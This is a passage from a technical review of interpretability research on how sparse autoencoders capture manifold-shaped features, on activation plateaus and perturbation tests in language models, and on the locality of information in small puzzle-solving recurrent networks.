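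They also prove that an ideal sparse decoder will capture a manifold if the dictionary contains k features spanning its subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of features has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a plane (k = 2), the limit is 1/3, so features must be more than about 70 degrees apart. Tiles 20 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.94, far above this limit.

To see which form appears in practice, the researchers built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed these in 128 dimensions, mixed a few at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, varying k, the number of features active at once. Capture was best near k = 4. With fewer active features, the SAE shattered the manifolds, and with more it diluted them over redundant features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary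 by the company behind the study, places dilution between shattering and capture. The two orderings are compatible because the first is based on the number of active features and the second on how much different points share features.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active features, and found dilution. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the dimension of each manifold's subspace. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Ablating the feature that fires most strongly for 1987 might therefore remove the information that the year ends in 7 but leave the information that it falls in the 1980s.

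Dilution also makes it harder to choose features for a joint ablation. Tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so a search for similar decoder directions can miss half the group. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which gives each pair of features a coupling that is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Captured manifolds produce mostly positive couplings, shattered ones negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture. In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. Engels and colleagues did find the weekday plane using similarity, so it can still work in some cases.

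### Why training splits a circle

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that standard SAEs have a reason to tile. Suppose a network's "true" feature fills d dimensions and has length t. A dictionary that uses at most k directions at a time, with k smaller than d, needs at least

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions to reconstruct every point of the feature to within ε, where C does not depend on ε. For a circle (d = 2) with one active direction at a time, N grows in proportion to t/ε. An error of a tenth of the radius requires 16 evenly spaced lines through the centre, or 32 features if strengths cannot be negative. Neighbouring features are then about 11 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.98. For a sphere in three dimensions, the same precision requires at least 200 lines. If the dictionary can use two directions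 at once, two perpendicular ones are enough for the circle, as long as negative strengths are allowed.

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE might not learn those two directions. Standard training often penalises the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a weight λ. A point halfway between two perpendicular features needs a strength of 0.71t on each, giving a penalty of about 1.41λt. A single feature pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to λt. It would also lower the penalty for nearby points, and the same argument then applies to the remaining gaps between features. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that this continues until every point lies within an angle of roughly λ/t of some feature, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(d − 1) features.

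The proof shows that the two-feature dictionary is not optimal under this objective if there is at least one spare feature and λ is small. It does not show that training always ends in a fine tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi construct a path from the two-feature solution to a better one, but the loss is flat along the first part, so an optimiser starting there might not move. The argument also assumes that only one such feature is active and that its angles are spread evenly around the circle, whereas seven fixed weekday positions would need at most seven directions. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so this part of the proof does not cover them.

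Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, gives each dictionary entry several decoder directions and limits how many entries are active, not how many directions. A penalty discourages each entry from using more dimensions than it needs. They prove that when a single feature is active, every optimal solution puts its whole subspace into one entry, if the entry is wide enough and the penalty is small enough. On a benchmark for feature absorption, the average absorption rate fell from 37.2% to 6.6% in GPT-2 and from 24.0% to 18.3% in Mistral 7B, with half the training data. Ablating one entry can remove a whole plane, so the researcher does not have to find all the tiles first.

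### A tiled circle with seven days

Suppose an SAE covers a circle of radius 1 with a feature every 20 degrees. The days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4. If the activation is at 10 degrees, the features at 0 and 20 degrees are both active, each with a strength of 1/(2 cos 10°) = 0.508. A later layer picks the nearest day.

Removing either of the two features, which are at 0 and 20 degrees, leaves the activation at the angle of the other. Both angles are closer to Monday than to Tuesday, since the boundary is at 25.7 degrees, so accuracy doesn't change. Rotating the original activation by 51.4 degrees moves it from 10 to 61.4 degrees and changes the answer to Tuesday.

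The last column of the table gives Monday's score minus Tuesday's, where a day's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation.

| Edit | Angle | Length | Nearest day | Monday's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10° | 1 | Monday | 0.235 |
| Remove the feature at 0° | 20° | 0.508 | Monday | 0.044 |
| Remove the feature at 20° | 0° | 0.508 | Monday | 0.191 |
| Remove both | None | 0 | None | 0 |
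| Rotate by 51.4° | 61.4° | 1 | Tuesday | −0.507 |
| Rotate by 29.4° | 39.4° | 1 | Tuesday | −0.205 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the rotation by 51.4 degrees moves the activation a distance of 0.868, while each ablation moves it by 0.508. The last row corrects for this with a rotation of 29.4 degrees, which covers exactly the same distance as one ablation and also changes the answer. Direction matters as well as size, since the same rotation in the other direction would take the activation to −19.4 degrees and leave Monday the nearest day.

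The rotation is also an edit to SAE features, so its success is not evidence against them. At 61.4 degrees, the active features are those at 60 and 80 degrees, with strengths of 0.931 and 0.073. Turning the activation by 51.4 degrees is the same as switching off the features at 0 and 20 degrees and switching on the features at 60 and 80 degrees at those strengths. "Two active features" and "a point at 10 degrees" describe the same vector. A successful rotation shows that changing four features together in the right proportions has an effect that removing either of the two originally active features does not.

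Gurnee and colleagues call this relationship a duality. They found their counting curve by looking at individual features, then used the curve because it made the computation easier to describe. In their view, a list of features breaks the mechanism into many small parts and interactions, and a geometric description can reduce that complexity when the researcher knows which quantity to look for.

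### Does geometry predict more than redundancy?

Ivanov and colleagues go further and suggest that the functions of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reside in collective geometric structure, not in individual directions. They cite work by Prakash and colleagues in which inducing refusals in this model required ablating 2,538 SAE features, and backup features became active when others were suppressed.

A large set of redundant features would produce the same observations. Ablating a few of them would leave the pattern intact, removing it would require ablating many together, and self-repair would account for the backups. To support the geometric claim, an experiment has to test something that redundancy does not predict.

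The tiled circle gives one such prediction. Suppose the two active features were duplicates, both pointing at 10 degrees. Removing either would leave the angle unchanged and halve Monday's lead to about 0.118. With tiles, the lead drops to 0.044 or 0.191, depending on which tile is removed, because the two removals turn the activation in different directions. Accuracy is the same in all four cases, so the experimenter has to measure the lead to distinguish tiles from duplicates. For a finer quantity, such as a character count, removing the lower of two active tiles should make the model behave as if the line were longer, and removing the upper one should make it behave as if the line were shorter.

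The intervention experiments also go beyond what redundancy predicts, to different degrees. Redundancy among Monday features doesn't predict which answers should appear as an intervention moves the representation from Monday to Thursday, or that the angle should matter more than the radius. The attention heads that rotate one counting curve onto another are the clearest case, because a single rotation explains how they work for every line width. But all these examples involve concepts with a known order. For refusals, nobody in this work has specified a shape or tested where moving along it should lead, so the geometric explanation makes no predictions beyond those of redundancy.

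Ma and colleagues' rotation test also provides evidence for individual features. The features' separate effects predicted the joint effect better than the separate effects of arbitrary mixtures from the same subspace did.

Ivanov and colleagues' own theory deals with a different problem, which is how to find out which features share a subspace. They combine the feature directions w_i into a matrix called the frame operator, F = Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ, which stays the same however the features are numbered. For their example of rock, paper and scissors in a plane and heads and tails on a separate axis,

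F = 1.5 P_plane + 2 P_axis,

where each P projects onto one of the two subspaces. The numbers 1.5 and 2 are eigenvalues of F, and the share of a feature's squared length in each corresponding subspace is its spectral measure. "Rock" lies entirely in the first subspace and "heads" in the second. Dividing a feature's squared length by the eigenvalue also gives its share of the available dimensions, which is 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads". Ivanov and colleagues prove that in a toy model with no spare capacity, every feature settles into a single such subspace.

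This calculation could help a researcher choose which features to ablate together. But it can merge unrelated groups, because two triangles in separate planes would have the same eigenvalue and appear as one four-dimensional subspace. It also uses only the feature directions, so it describes how they are arranged but not what later layers do with them.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more generally that the arrangement of features matters, because a perfect list of features and their descriptions would still not explain why the weekdays lie in order. The essay suggests that circles are the easiest such structures to see, because they are two-dimensional and familiar from earlier work, and that many others probably remain unnoticed. But it also warns that a powerful enough method can find structure that the model cannot use.

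### A test that came out the other way

Researchers can use holonomy to measure geometric structure without first choosing a concept. Holonomy is the amount an arrow has rotated after someone carries it around a closed loop on a surface without turning it along the way. The arrow comes back unchanged on a flat sheet, but on a globe, carrying it from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around, and back to the pole rotates it by 90 degrees. For small loops, the rotation divided by the enclosed area measures how curved the surface is.

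*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) applied this idea to the step from layer 12 to layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B. Two directions in the layer-12 activation define a plane, and the network's derivatives give their images in the next layer. These images change slightly around a small loop in the plane. Richards chained the changes together to get the total rotation, then divided it by the area of the loop after the next layer transforms it.

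Richards expected more holonomy in planes spanned by two active SAE features than in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. He preregistered the hypothesis, analysis and decision rules before looking at the measurements. For each of 390 activations from Wikipedia text, he measured holonomy at two magnitudes in both kinds of plane and in planes spanned by random directions.

The result was the opposite of the prediction. Planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy (difference in log holonomy −0.294, 95% confidence interval −0.440 to −0.149), and the difference was negative at both magnitudes.

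The cause of the gap is unclear. The comparison planes also contain an active feature, so the experiment compares planes with two active features to planes with one, rather than meaningful directions to meaningless ones. Richards also chose the most strongly active pairs that met his geometric criteria, and the network may respond more smoothly along directions it uses heavily. To match the magnitudes, he moved the centres of the loops, typically by more than ten times the loop's radius, so many of the new centres may not have been natural activations. In a later check, differences in how far the procedure stretched or distorted the arrows accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap. This could reflect the real mechanism or a flaw in the measurement. The random planes overlapped too little with the others in magnitude for a fair three-way comparison.

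The study also measures a different kind of curvature from that of a weekday circle or a counting curve. Activations at one layer form those shapes, whereas holonomy here depends on how the next layer bends the space around a single activation. If a circle lies in a plane where the next layer acts almost linearly, it would show almost no holonomy even if the model relied on it completely. The result counts against the narrower idea that strongly active SAE features mark where the network's response is most curved.

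## Evidence from finite perturbations

Researchers can test finite perturbations even where nobody has found a manifold, because they need only a direction and a size, whereas steering along a manifold requires a concept with a known order. They move an activation progressively further from its original position and record the distance at which later layers start to respond.

### Rotating an activation

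Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small. They gave the model ten-token passages of web text, took the activation a at the last token after the first layer, and turned it towards another direction d while keeping its length constant:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d_⊥ / ‖d_⊥‖

Here α is the angle of rotation and d_⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. They inserted the rotated activation, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the new and original outputs. Plotting the divergence against the angle gives a response curve. Fixing the length separates the effect of direction from that of length, but the edits are not small. The activation moves a distance of 2‖a‖ sin(α/2), which at 40 degrees is 68% of its length.

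Rotating a real activation in random directions barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This region of little change around a real activation is its activation plateau. Rotating an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, changed the output immediately.

Beyond the edge of one plateau there is often another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's and usually crossed a single sharp boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along the way. Dissimilar prompts lay on different plateaus. The boundaries sharpened during training and were sharper in larger models, while randomly initialised models had no plateaus.

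Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. They used pairs of texts that differed only in the last token. Some pairs produced plateaus, while others gave a nearly straight response curve. Where plateaus appeared, each successive layer flattened them and sharpened the boundary between them. They then fixed the output of one type of layer at its average over all the steps, so it could not respond to the changing input. Freezing the attention layers made little difference, but freezing the MLP layers eliminated the plateaus.

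They also measured the Jacobian of the MLP layers at each step. Its overall size was low on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary, so a gradient taken at the centre of a plateau reveals little about the response beyond the boundary. Suppose the response at α degrees is 1/(1 + e^((40 − α)/5)). The slope at the starting point is 0.000067 per degree, so a linear estimate predicts a change of 0.004 for a 60-degree rotation, whereas the actual change is 0.98.

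The error can be much smaller late in a network. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced activations at layer 54 of the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B. The replacements changed the correct answer's lead over a rival by 0.90 logits on average, and estimates from the gradient at the starting point were off by an average of 0.18. Averaging the gradient along the whole path reduced the error to 0.13. This average would match the effect in exact arithmetic, so the remaining error probably comes from the model's limited numerical precision.

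Plateaus could also explain null results from feature ablation. If a feature's strength is small compared with the length of the whole activation, ablating the feature may leave the activation inside the plateau whatever the feature represents. Pushing the activation further in the same direction could show where the plateau ends, but it would make the feature's strength negative, which never happens on real inputs.

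### Sensitive directions and the choice of baseline

A plateau can be narrower in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that an activation could be pushed less far towards another real activation than towards a random one before the output changed. They suggested that the network corrects small errors in its features. A random push would add a little noise to many features, which the network would suppress. A push of the same length towards a real activation would change fewer features by larger amounts, and some of those changes would be too large for the network to suppress.

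The result depends on how random directions are chosen. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. An isotropic random direction, one equally likely to point anywhere, lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and later layers respond weakly to it. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore drew their random targets from a distribution with the covariance of real activations.

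Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a further problem, which is that the direction from the original activation to a target is x_target − x_base, so moving along it also removes part of the original activation. They replaced it with the difference between two other activations and tested about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. With this change, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between covariance-matched random ones. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he had become less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

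SAE features gave a similarly mixed result. Pushing along the decoder directions of features that were inactive in the passage always changed the output more than isotropic pushes did. The effect was larger than that of the covariance-matched baseline for some SAEs and smaller for others. The output was more sensitive to the directions of sparser SAEs, and Lee and Heimersheim suggest this may simply be because those directions lie closer to the directions of greatest variance. A comparison with isotropic noise alone therefore cannot show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

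Earlier work found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed predictions far more than an isotropic perturbation of the same length, which made the reconstruction error seem unusually harmful. Covariance-matched perturbations are a better baseline, and at layer 6, those of the same length changed predictions about as much as the reconstruction did, although the comparison varied from layer to layer.

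Removing something may also have a different effect from adding the same amount. Lee and Heimersheim connect the strong effect of subtracting x_base with an earlier observation that ablating a feature changes the output much more than doubling the feature does. A plateau measured with random perturbations may therefore overstate how much can be removed without changing the output much.

### Feature-specific error correction

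A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the false readings that interference causes without suppressing the real ones. It should therefore tolerate a push along an arbitrary direction better than a push along one of its features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) named this property and devised a test for it in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

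Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions. They computed each one by averaging the difference in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 directions, with 14 for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, 10 for natural languages, and 9 for programming languages. They then formed 318 pairs of these directions that were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.1.

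The main experiment used 30 anchors, each the layer-2 activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of a five-token web prompt. The researchers rotated each anchor, measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, and took the median over the 30 anchors. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest response along each direction and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two.

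Next they rotated the anchors towards mixtures of the two directions,

d(φ) = cos φ · d_1 + sin φ · d_2,

after making d_1 and d_2 perpendicular to each other and to the anchor. Their model assumes that the response depends on the sum

Σ w_i |f_i · v|^p,

where v is the displacement, the f_i are the directions that matter, the weights w_i measure how sensitive the network is to each, and p is an exponent to be fitted. Suppose d_1 breaks the plateau at angle α_1 and d_2 at α_2. Setting the sum equal to its value at the edge gives the angle α(φ) at which a mixture breaks it:

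(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α_1)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α_2)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse, a closed curve that is an ellipse when p = 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows. Dividing by sin α_1 and sin α_2 removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so the exponent measures only how mixtures compare with the pure directions.

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation reduces to

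sin α(45°) / sin α_1 = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p = 2 the ratio is 1. The mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either pure direction, so nothing distinguishes d_1 and d_2 from any other perpendicular pair in their plane. At p = 3 the ratio is 1.12, so the mixture breaks the plateau at a larger angle than a pure direction does. As p approaches infinity, the ratio approaches 1.41, and in the limit the plateau breaks only when the mixture's component along one direction is large enough to break it alone.

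The same limitation applies to the whole activation space. When p = 2, the sum equals vᵀAv with A = Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ, a weighted version of the frame operator that Ivanov and colleagues use. In n dimensions, A has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. If they are all equal, the network responds equally to every direction. If they differ, some mixtures of the strongest features produce a larger response than the weakest feature does. An exponent of 2 therefore cannot make every feature stand out from the mixtures, especially when there are more features than dimensions, but an exponent above 2 can.

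The table gives the fitted exponents for Gemma-2-9B. MELBO directions come from a search for directions that cause the largest change in later layers. The last column gives how much larger sin α must be for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, calculated from the median exponent.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
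| Most active SAE features | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The preference for pure directions is consistent but small. If each of two contrastive directions breaks the plateau at 40 degrees, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture of the two breaks it at about 42 degrees.

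The random differences are the strictest control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made them with the same averaging procedure as the contrastive directions but paired the prompts at random, so they reflect the covariance of real activations without representing a concept. Their exponent stays close to 2, so covariance alone does not explain the result. Rotation also avoids the flaw in the earlier baseline, because a given angle removes the same share of the original activation in every direction.

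When the researchers gradually tilted the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across changes of model, layer, threshold, text source and measure of response. The evidence for SAE features is narrower because it comes from the 33 most active features of one dictionary for Gemma-2-9B.

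To check the method against known features, they applied it to a small denoising network with 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The exponents for the true features were between 3 and 3.4, and they fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the true ones. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. The language-model exponents could therefore come from directions that only approximate those to which the model responds more selectively. However, the small network's activation function, tanh³, suppresses small values by design, so this check shows that the test can detect error correction, but not that language models perform it.

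This sensitivity evidence favours individual directions. If later layers responded only to the size of a displacement within a plane, p would be 2. The preference for pure directions agrees with Ma and colleagues' rotation test.

However, the exponent does not rule out a geometric code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that real activations may lie on a manifold and that later layers may pull small displacements back onto it. Their main test also excludes overlapping contrastive pairs, so it does not examine directions like neighbouring tiles on a circle, which can have cosines above 0.9. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest exponent found some that did not otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 thus seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

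### Narrow subspaces and the rest of the residual stream

Perturbing one part of an activation may produce a much larger response only because that part has more dimensions. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared parts of very different sizes in ten instruction-tuned models. Guda first set aside the direction that promotes the model's predicted token, then divided the remaining space into three parts. A subspace of about four dimensions contained the largest differences between prompts, another of about ten contained the next largest, and the complement contained the remaining thousands of dimensions.

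Guda disturbed each part once, at an early layer, and measured the KL divergence of the next-token prediction. Scrambling the complement while preserving its length gave a divergence of 2.8 on average. Disturbing either narrow subspace gave between 0.005 and 0.052, and the complement's effect was 50 to 1,000 times as large.

The ranking reverses if the effect is divided by the number of dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions in the complement, its effect of 2.8 averages 0.0007 per dimension. Completely randomising the four-dimensional subspace gave 0.052, or 0.013 per dimension, almost 20 times as much. Effects do not divide evenly across dimensions, but the calculation shows that a large total need not mean that any particular direction in the complement matters much.

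Halving the complement's length without changing its direction gave a divergence of only 0.047, about the same as randomising the four-dimensional subspace. Guda concludes that the complement's direction matters much more than its length. But scrambling also moves the complement almost three times as far as halving does. It leaves the complement nearly perpendicular to where it started, a displacement of about 1.41 times its length, compared with 0.5 times for halving. If a plateau's edge lies between those distances, part of the 60-fold difference in effect comes from the size of the displacement.

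Later layers repaired much of the damage from disturbing the narrow subspaces, so the small effects do not show that the subspaces are unimportant. Guda rotated the part of the activation in the four-dimensional subspace by about 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven models without mixture-of-experts layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar recovery after adding a vector to the residual stream. The disturbed stream became more like the undisturbed one in later layers, and its displacement along the added direction shrank.

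To limit repair, Guda rotated the subspaces at a later layer and repeated the rotation for every generated token. The subspace with the largest prompt differences now had 12 dimensions. Rotating it changed the first generated token in 64% of cases, compared with 28% for the next subspace, which had 16 dimensions. Both rotations changed the text sooner than rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace did. Matching the number of dimensions revealed an influence that the comparison with the whole complement had hidden.

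### Counting sensitive SAE features

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used sensitivity to estimate how many features in a dictionary matter. They compared seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features. The number of features that fired regularly grew almost 16-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number they classed as causal grew only about fourfold, from 328 to 1,427.

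These counts are based on sensitivity to infinitesimal changes. Sarkar and Deka multiplied each feature's strength by the gradient and called a feature causal if the average product exceeded a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that the top 2% of features in the smallest dictionary passed, so the count of 328 follows from the definition. Only the growth in wider dictionaries is a finding, and it depends on the threshold. With a threshold one-tenth as large, the number of causal features grew 21-fold, faster than the number of features that fired.

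The gradient scores agreed well with exact activation patching, with a rank correlation of 0.84. They agreed much less with the effects of ablation, with a correlation of 0.36 when the researchers set features to zero and 0.19 when they set features to their averages. The second correlation was not clearly different from zero. The 1,427 features are therefore not a list of those whose removal changes the output most.

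Slow growth in the count could mean that wider dictionaries mostly add features the network does not use. Feature splitting would also slow growth, because each part of a split feature may fall below a threshold that the original passed. Sarkar and Deka suggest that splitting is why the count dipped to 171 at 65,536 features.

The number of causal features also depends heavily on the SAE's encoder. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one, while keeping the decoder, raised the number from 328 to 3,040 because almost every feature then fired. The language model had not changed, so the count is partly a property of the dictionary.

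### Activations outside the normal range

A network's response to a perturbed activation may not be evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that their results may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations leave their usual range. Rotating an activation by 40 degrees preserves its length but can still give it a combination of values that no text would produce.

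An activation assembled from SAE features does not necessarily behave like a real one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with random points and with two kinds of artificial activation made from SAE features. One kind matched the typical sparsity of real activations, and the other also matched relationships among their features. The experiment was repeated 1,000 times for each type of activation, each time pushing the activation towards a random one and recording when the change at layer 11 passed a fixed threshold. The artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

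The missing plateaus show that these combinations of features lack some property of real activations. That property could be a geometric relationship among the features, information in the reconstruction error, or something else that the construction failed to match. A perturbation that strongly affects an artificial activation may therefore have little effect on a real one.

### The patching illusion

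Even a patch that produces exactly the expected answer can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their simplest example has three hidden units, which take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is

2h_2 + h_3,

so it always equals x. The first unit contains the input, but nothing reads it. The second could influence the output, but it is always zero. The third does all the work.

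Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants to replace it with 3 by patching one direction, an equal mixture of the first two units. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the original input and (3, 0, 3) for the replacement. The difference between them along the chosen direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding this to the original gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The patch succeeds completely without changing the only unit that normally carries the information. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns that difference into a change in the output. Patching either unit alone does nothing, because the output does not depend on the first and the second is zero for both inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion and report examples in language models completing name prompts and recalling facts.

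Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would consider correct, so meeting it does not make an explanation wrong. They attributed the illusions reported in language models to how the earlier study had trained and evaluated its directions. Even so, the three-unit example still shows that a successful patch can depend on a unit that is inactive on every normal input.

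The example also shows that ablation can be more reliable than a sensitivity test, contrary to the usual worry about null ablations. Raising the second unit by 1 changes the output by 2, while raising the third by 1 changes it by only 1, so a sensitivity test would rank the unused unit above the one that carries the information. Ablation distinguishes them correctly, because setting the second unit to zero changes nothing and setting the third to zero removes the whole output.

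### Natural activations in an unnatural combination

Inserting an activation from a real prompt avoids artificial vectors, but the result can still differ from that of changing the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested this with logic questions and reworded versions meant to preserve their meaning. For 601 pairs, they took the last-token activation at layer 54 from the reworded question and inserted it while Qwen3-32B processed the original.

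Rewording the whole prompt changed the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival by 1.15 logits on average, compared with 0.90 for the patch. For individual pairs, the two effects differed by 0.39 logits on average. The patch changes the activation at one position and leaves the others unchanged, so the network receives a combination of activations that neither prompt would produce.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the size of an edit could explain its effect. They took 72 reworded multiple-choice questions that Qwen answered incorrectly and moved each activation halfway towards its value for the original wording. This raised the correct answer's lead by 2.15 logits and corrected 51% of the answers. Random edits of the same size raised it by 0.01 and corrected 3%, so direction mattered far more than size.

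Random edits are an easy standard to beat, because a step straight towards the original activation also reduces the distance to it as much as any step of that length can. In Gemma 4 31B, the researchers used a control that matched this distance as well. They took a correction u from another question and compared it with its mirror image,

u′ = 2(e · u)e − u,

where e is the direction from the current activation to the original one. Both corrections have the same length and bring the activation equally close to the original. They differ only in their sideways component, which points in opposite directions.

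If the borrowed corrections captured something the network uses to recover from rewording, they should work better than their mirror images. Hu and colleagues measured how much each reduced the difference from the original question's activation seven layers later. The network was sensitive to the sideways direction, but when the correction came from a question reworded in a different way, its mirror image reduced the difference more in 38 of 48 cases.

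## Systems tested by both removal and perturbation

Ablations and perturbations are easier to compare when researchers apply both to the same system. Two groups have done so with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that revises its answer to a puzzle many times. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the network and tested it on hard Sudoku puzzles, finding the best route through a 30-by-30 maze, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

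HRM has 27 million parameters and keeps two activations for each cell of the puzzle, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H, each with 512 dimensions. Two modules update them in turn:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the embedded puzzle, which the network receives at every low-level update. Each step consists of four low-level and two high-level updates, and the network takes up to 16 steps before it reads the answer from z_H. The related Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single module for both kinds of update.

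### How far a disturbance spreads

Miyanishi and Morimura asked whether information in these networks stays close to the cell it came from. They added noise to the activation at one cell, v, and measured A(u, v), the distance that the activation at each cell u moved as a result. Interaction locality is the share of this movement inside a neighbourhood N(v) that they fixed beforehand:

L(v) = Σ A(u, v) over u in N(v) / Σ A(u, v) over all u

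In Sudoku the neighbourhood is the 3-by-3 box, in a maze it is the cells within one step along the route, and in ARC-AGI it is the single-coloured object containing the cell. An even spread over a Sudoku grid would put 9/81, or 11.1%, in the box. For Sudoku and the mazes, the researchers set the noise to lower performance at the disturbed cell by about 30%.

| Network and task | Even spread | Measured locality, high-level state |
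|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | 2.6% | 37.3% |
| HRM, Sudoku | 11.1% | 37.4% |
| HRM, ARC-AGI | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| TRM, mazes | 2.6% | 58.0% |
| TRM, Sudoku | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| TRM, ARC-AGI | 31.4% | 75.4% |

The high-level state was at least as local as the low-level state in all six cases. The gap was tiny for HRM on Sudoku and very large for TRM on mazes, where the low-level figure was 3.2%. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that high-level updates write information locally and that repeated updates then spread it across the puzzle.

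However, high locality in Sudoku need not mean that the network treats the box as a unit, because each neighbourhood includes the disturbed cell. Suppose that 30.4% of the movement in HRM's Sudoku grid stays at that cell and the rest spreads evenly over the other 80. The other eight cells in the box then get a tenth of the remaining 69.6%, or about 7%, bringing the box's total to the measured 37.4%.

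A further analysis leaves out the disturbed cell's effect on itself and sorts the remaining pairs of cells by the Sudoku rule that links them. If the effects did not depend on these rules, 10% would fall on pairs in the same box, 7.5% each on other pairs in the same row or column, and 75% on unrelated pairs. The researchers compared these shares with results from adding noise to cells, ablating the 30 SAE features with the largest effect on the output, and calculating the Jacobian. For HRM's low-level state, about 25% of the Jacobian's total fell on column pairs, more than three times the expected share. The effects of noise and ablation stayed close to the expected shares for every kind of pair.

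Miyanishi and Morimura infer that sensitivity to the rules is "a collective property of the full representational geometry" rather than a property of individual sparse features. That is possible, but the experiment does not contrast a null ablation with a positive perturbation, because the finite perturbation also gave a null result. The Jacobian analysis does not show whether the code is sparse or collective either, because it reduces J, the 512 × 512 table of derivatives for each pair of cells, to its overall magnitude.

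The noise and the Jacobian should agree when the noise is weak. A small random displacement σε at one cell moves another by about σJε, and the average squared length of that movement is σ²‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the size the Jacobian analysis uses. Either the noise was too strong for this approximation or the two procedures measured different things. Repeating the experiment with weaker noise would help tell which.

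The ablations also differ from the Jacobian because they measure changes in the output scores, after later updates may have spread the effect, and because one feature may be active in many cells at once. Even so, the two methods gave partly similar results about which positions in HRM's Sudoku grids act locally (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation was close to zero for HRM on mazes and TRM on Sudoku.

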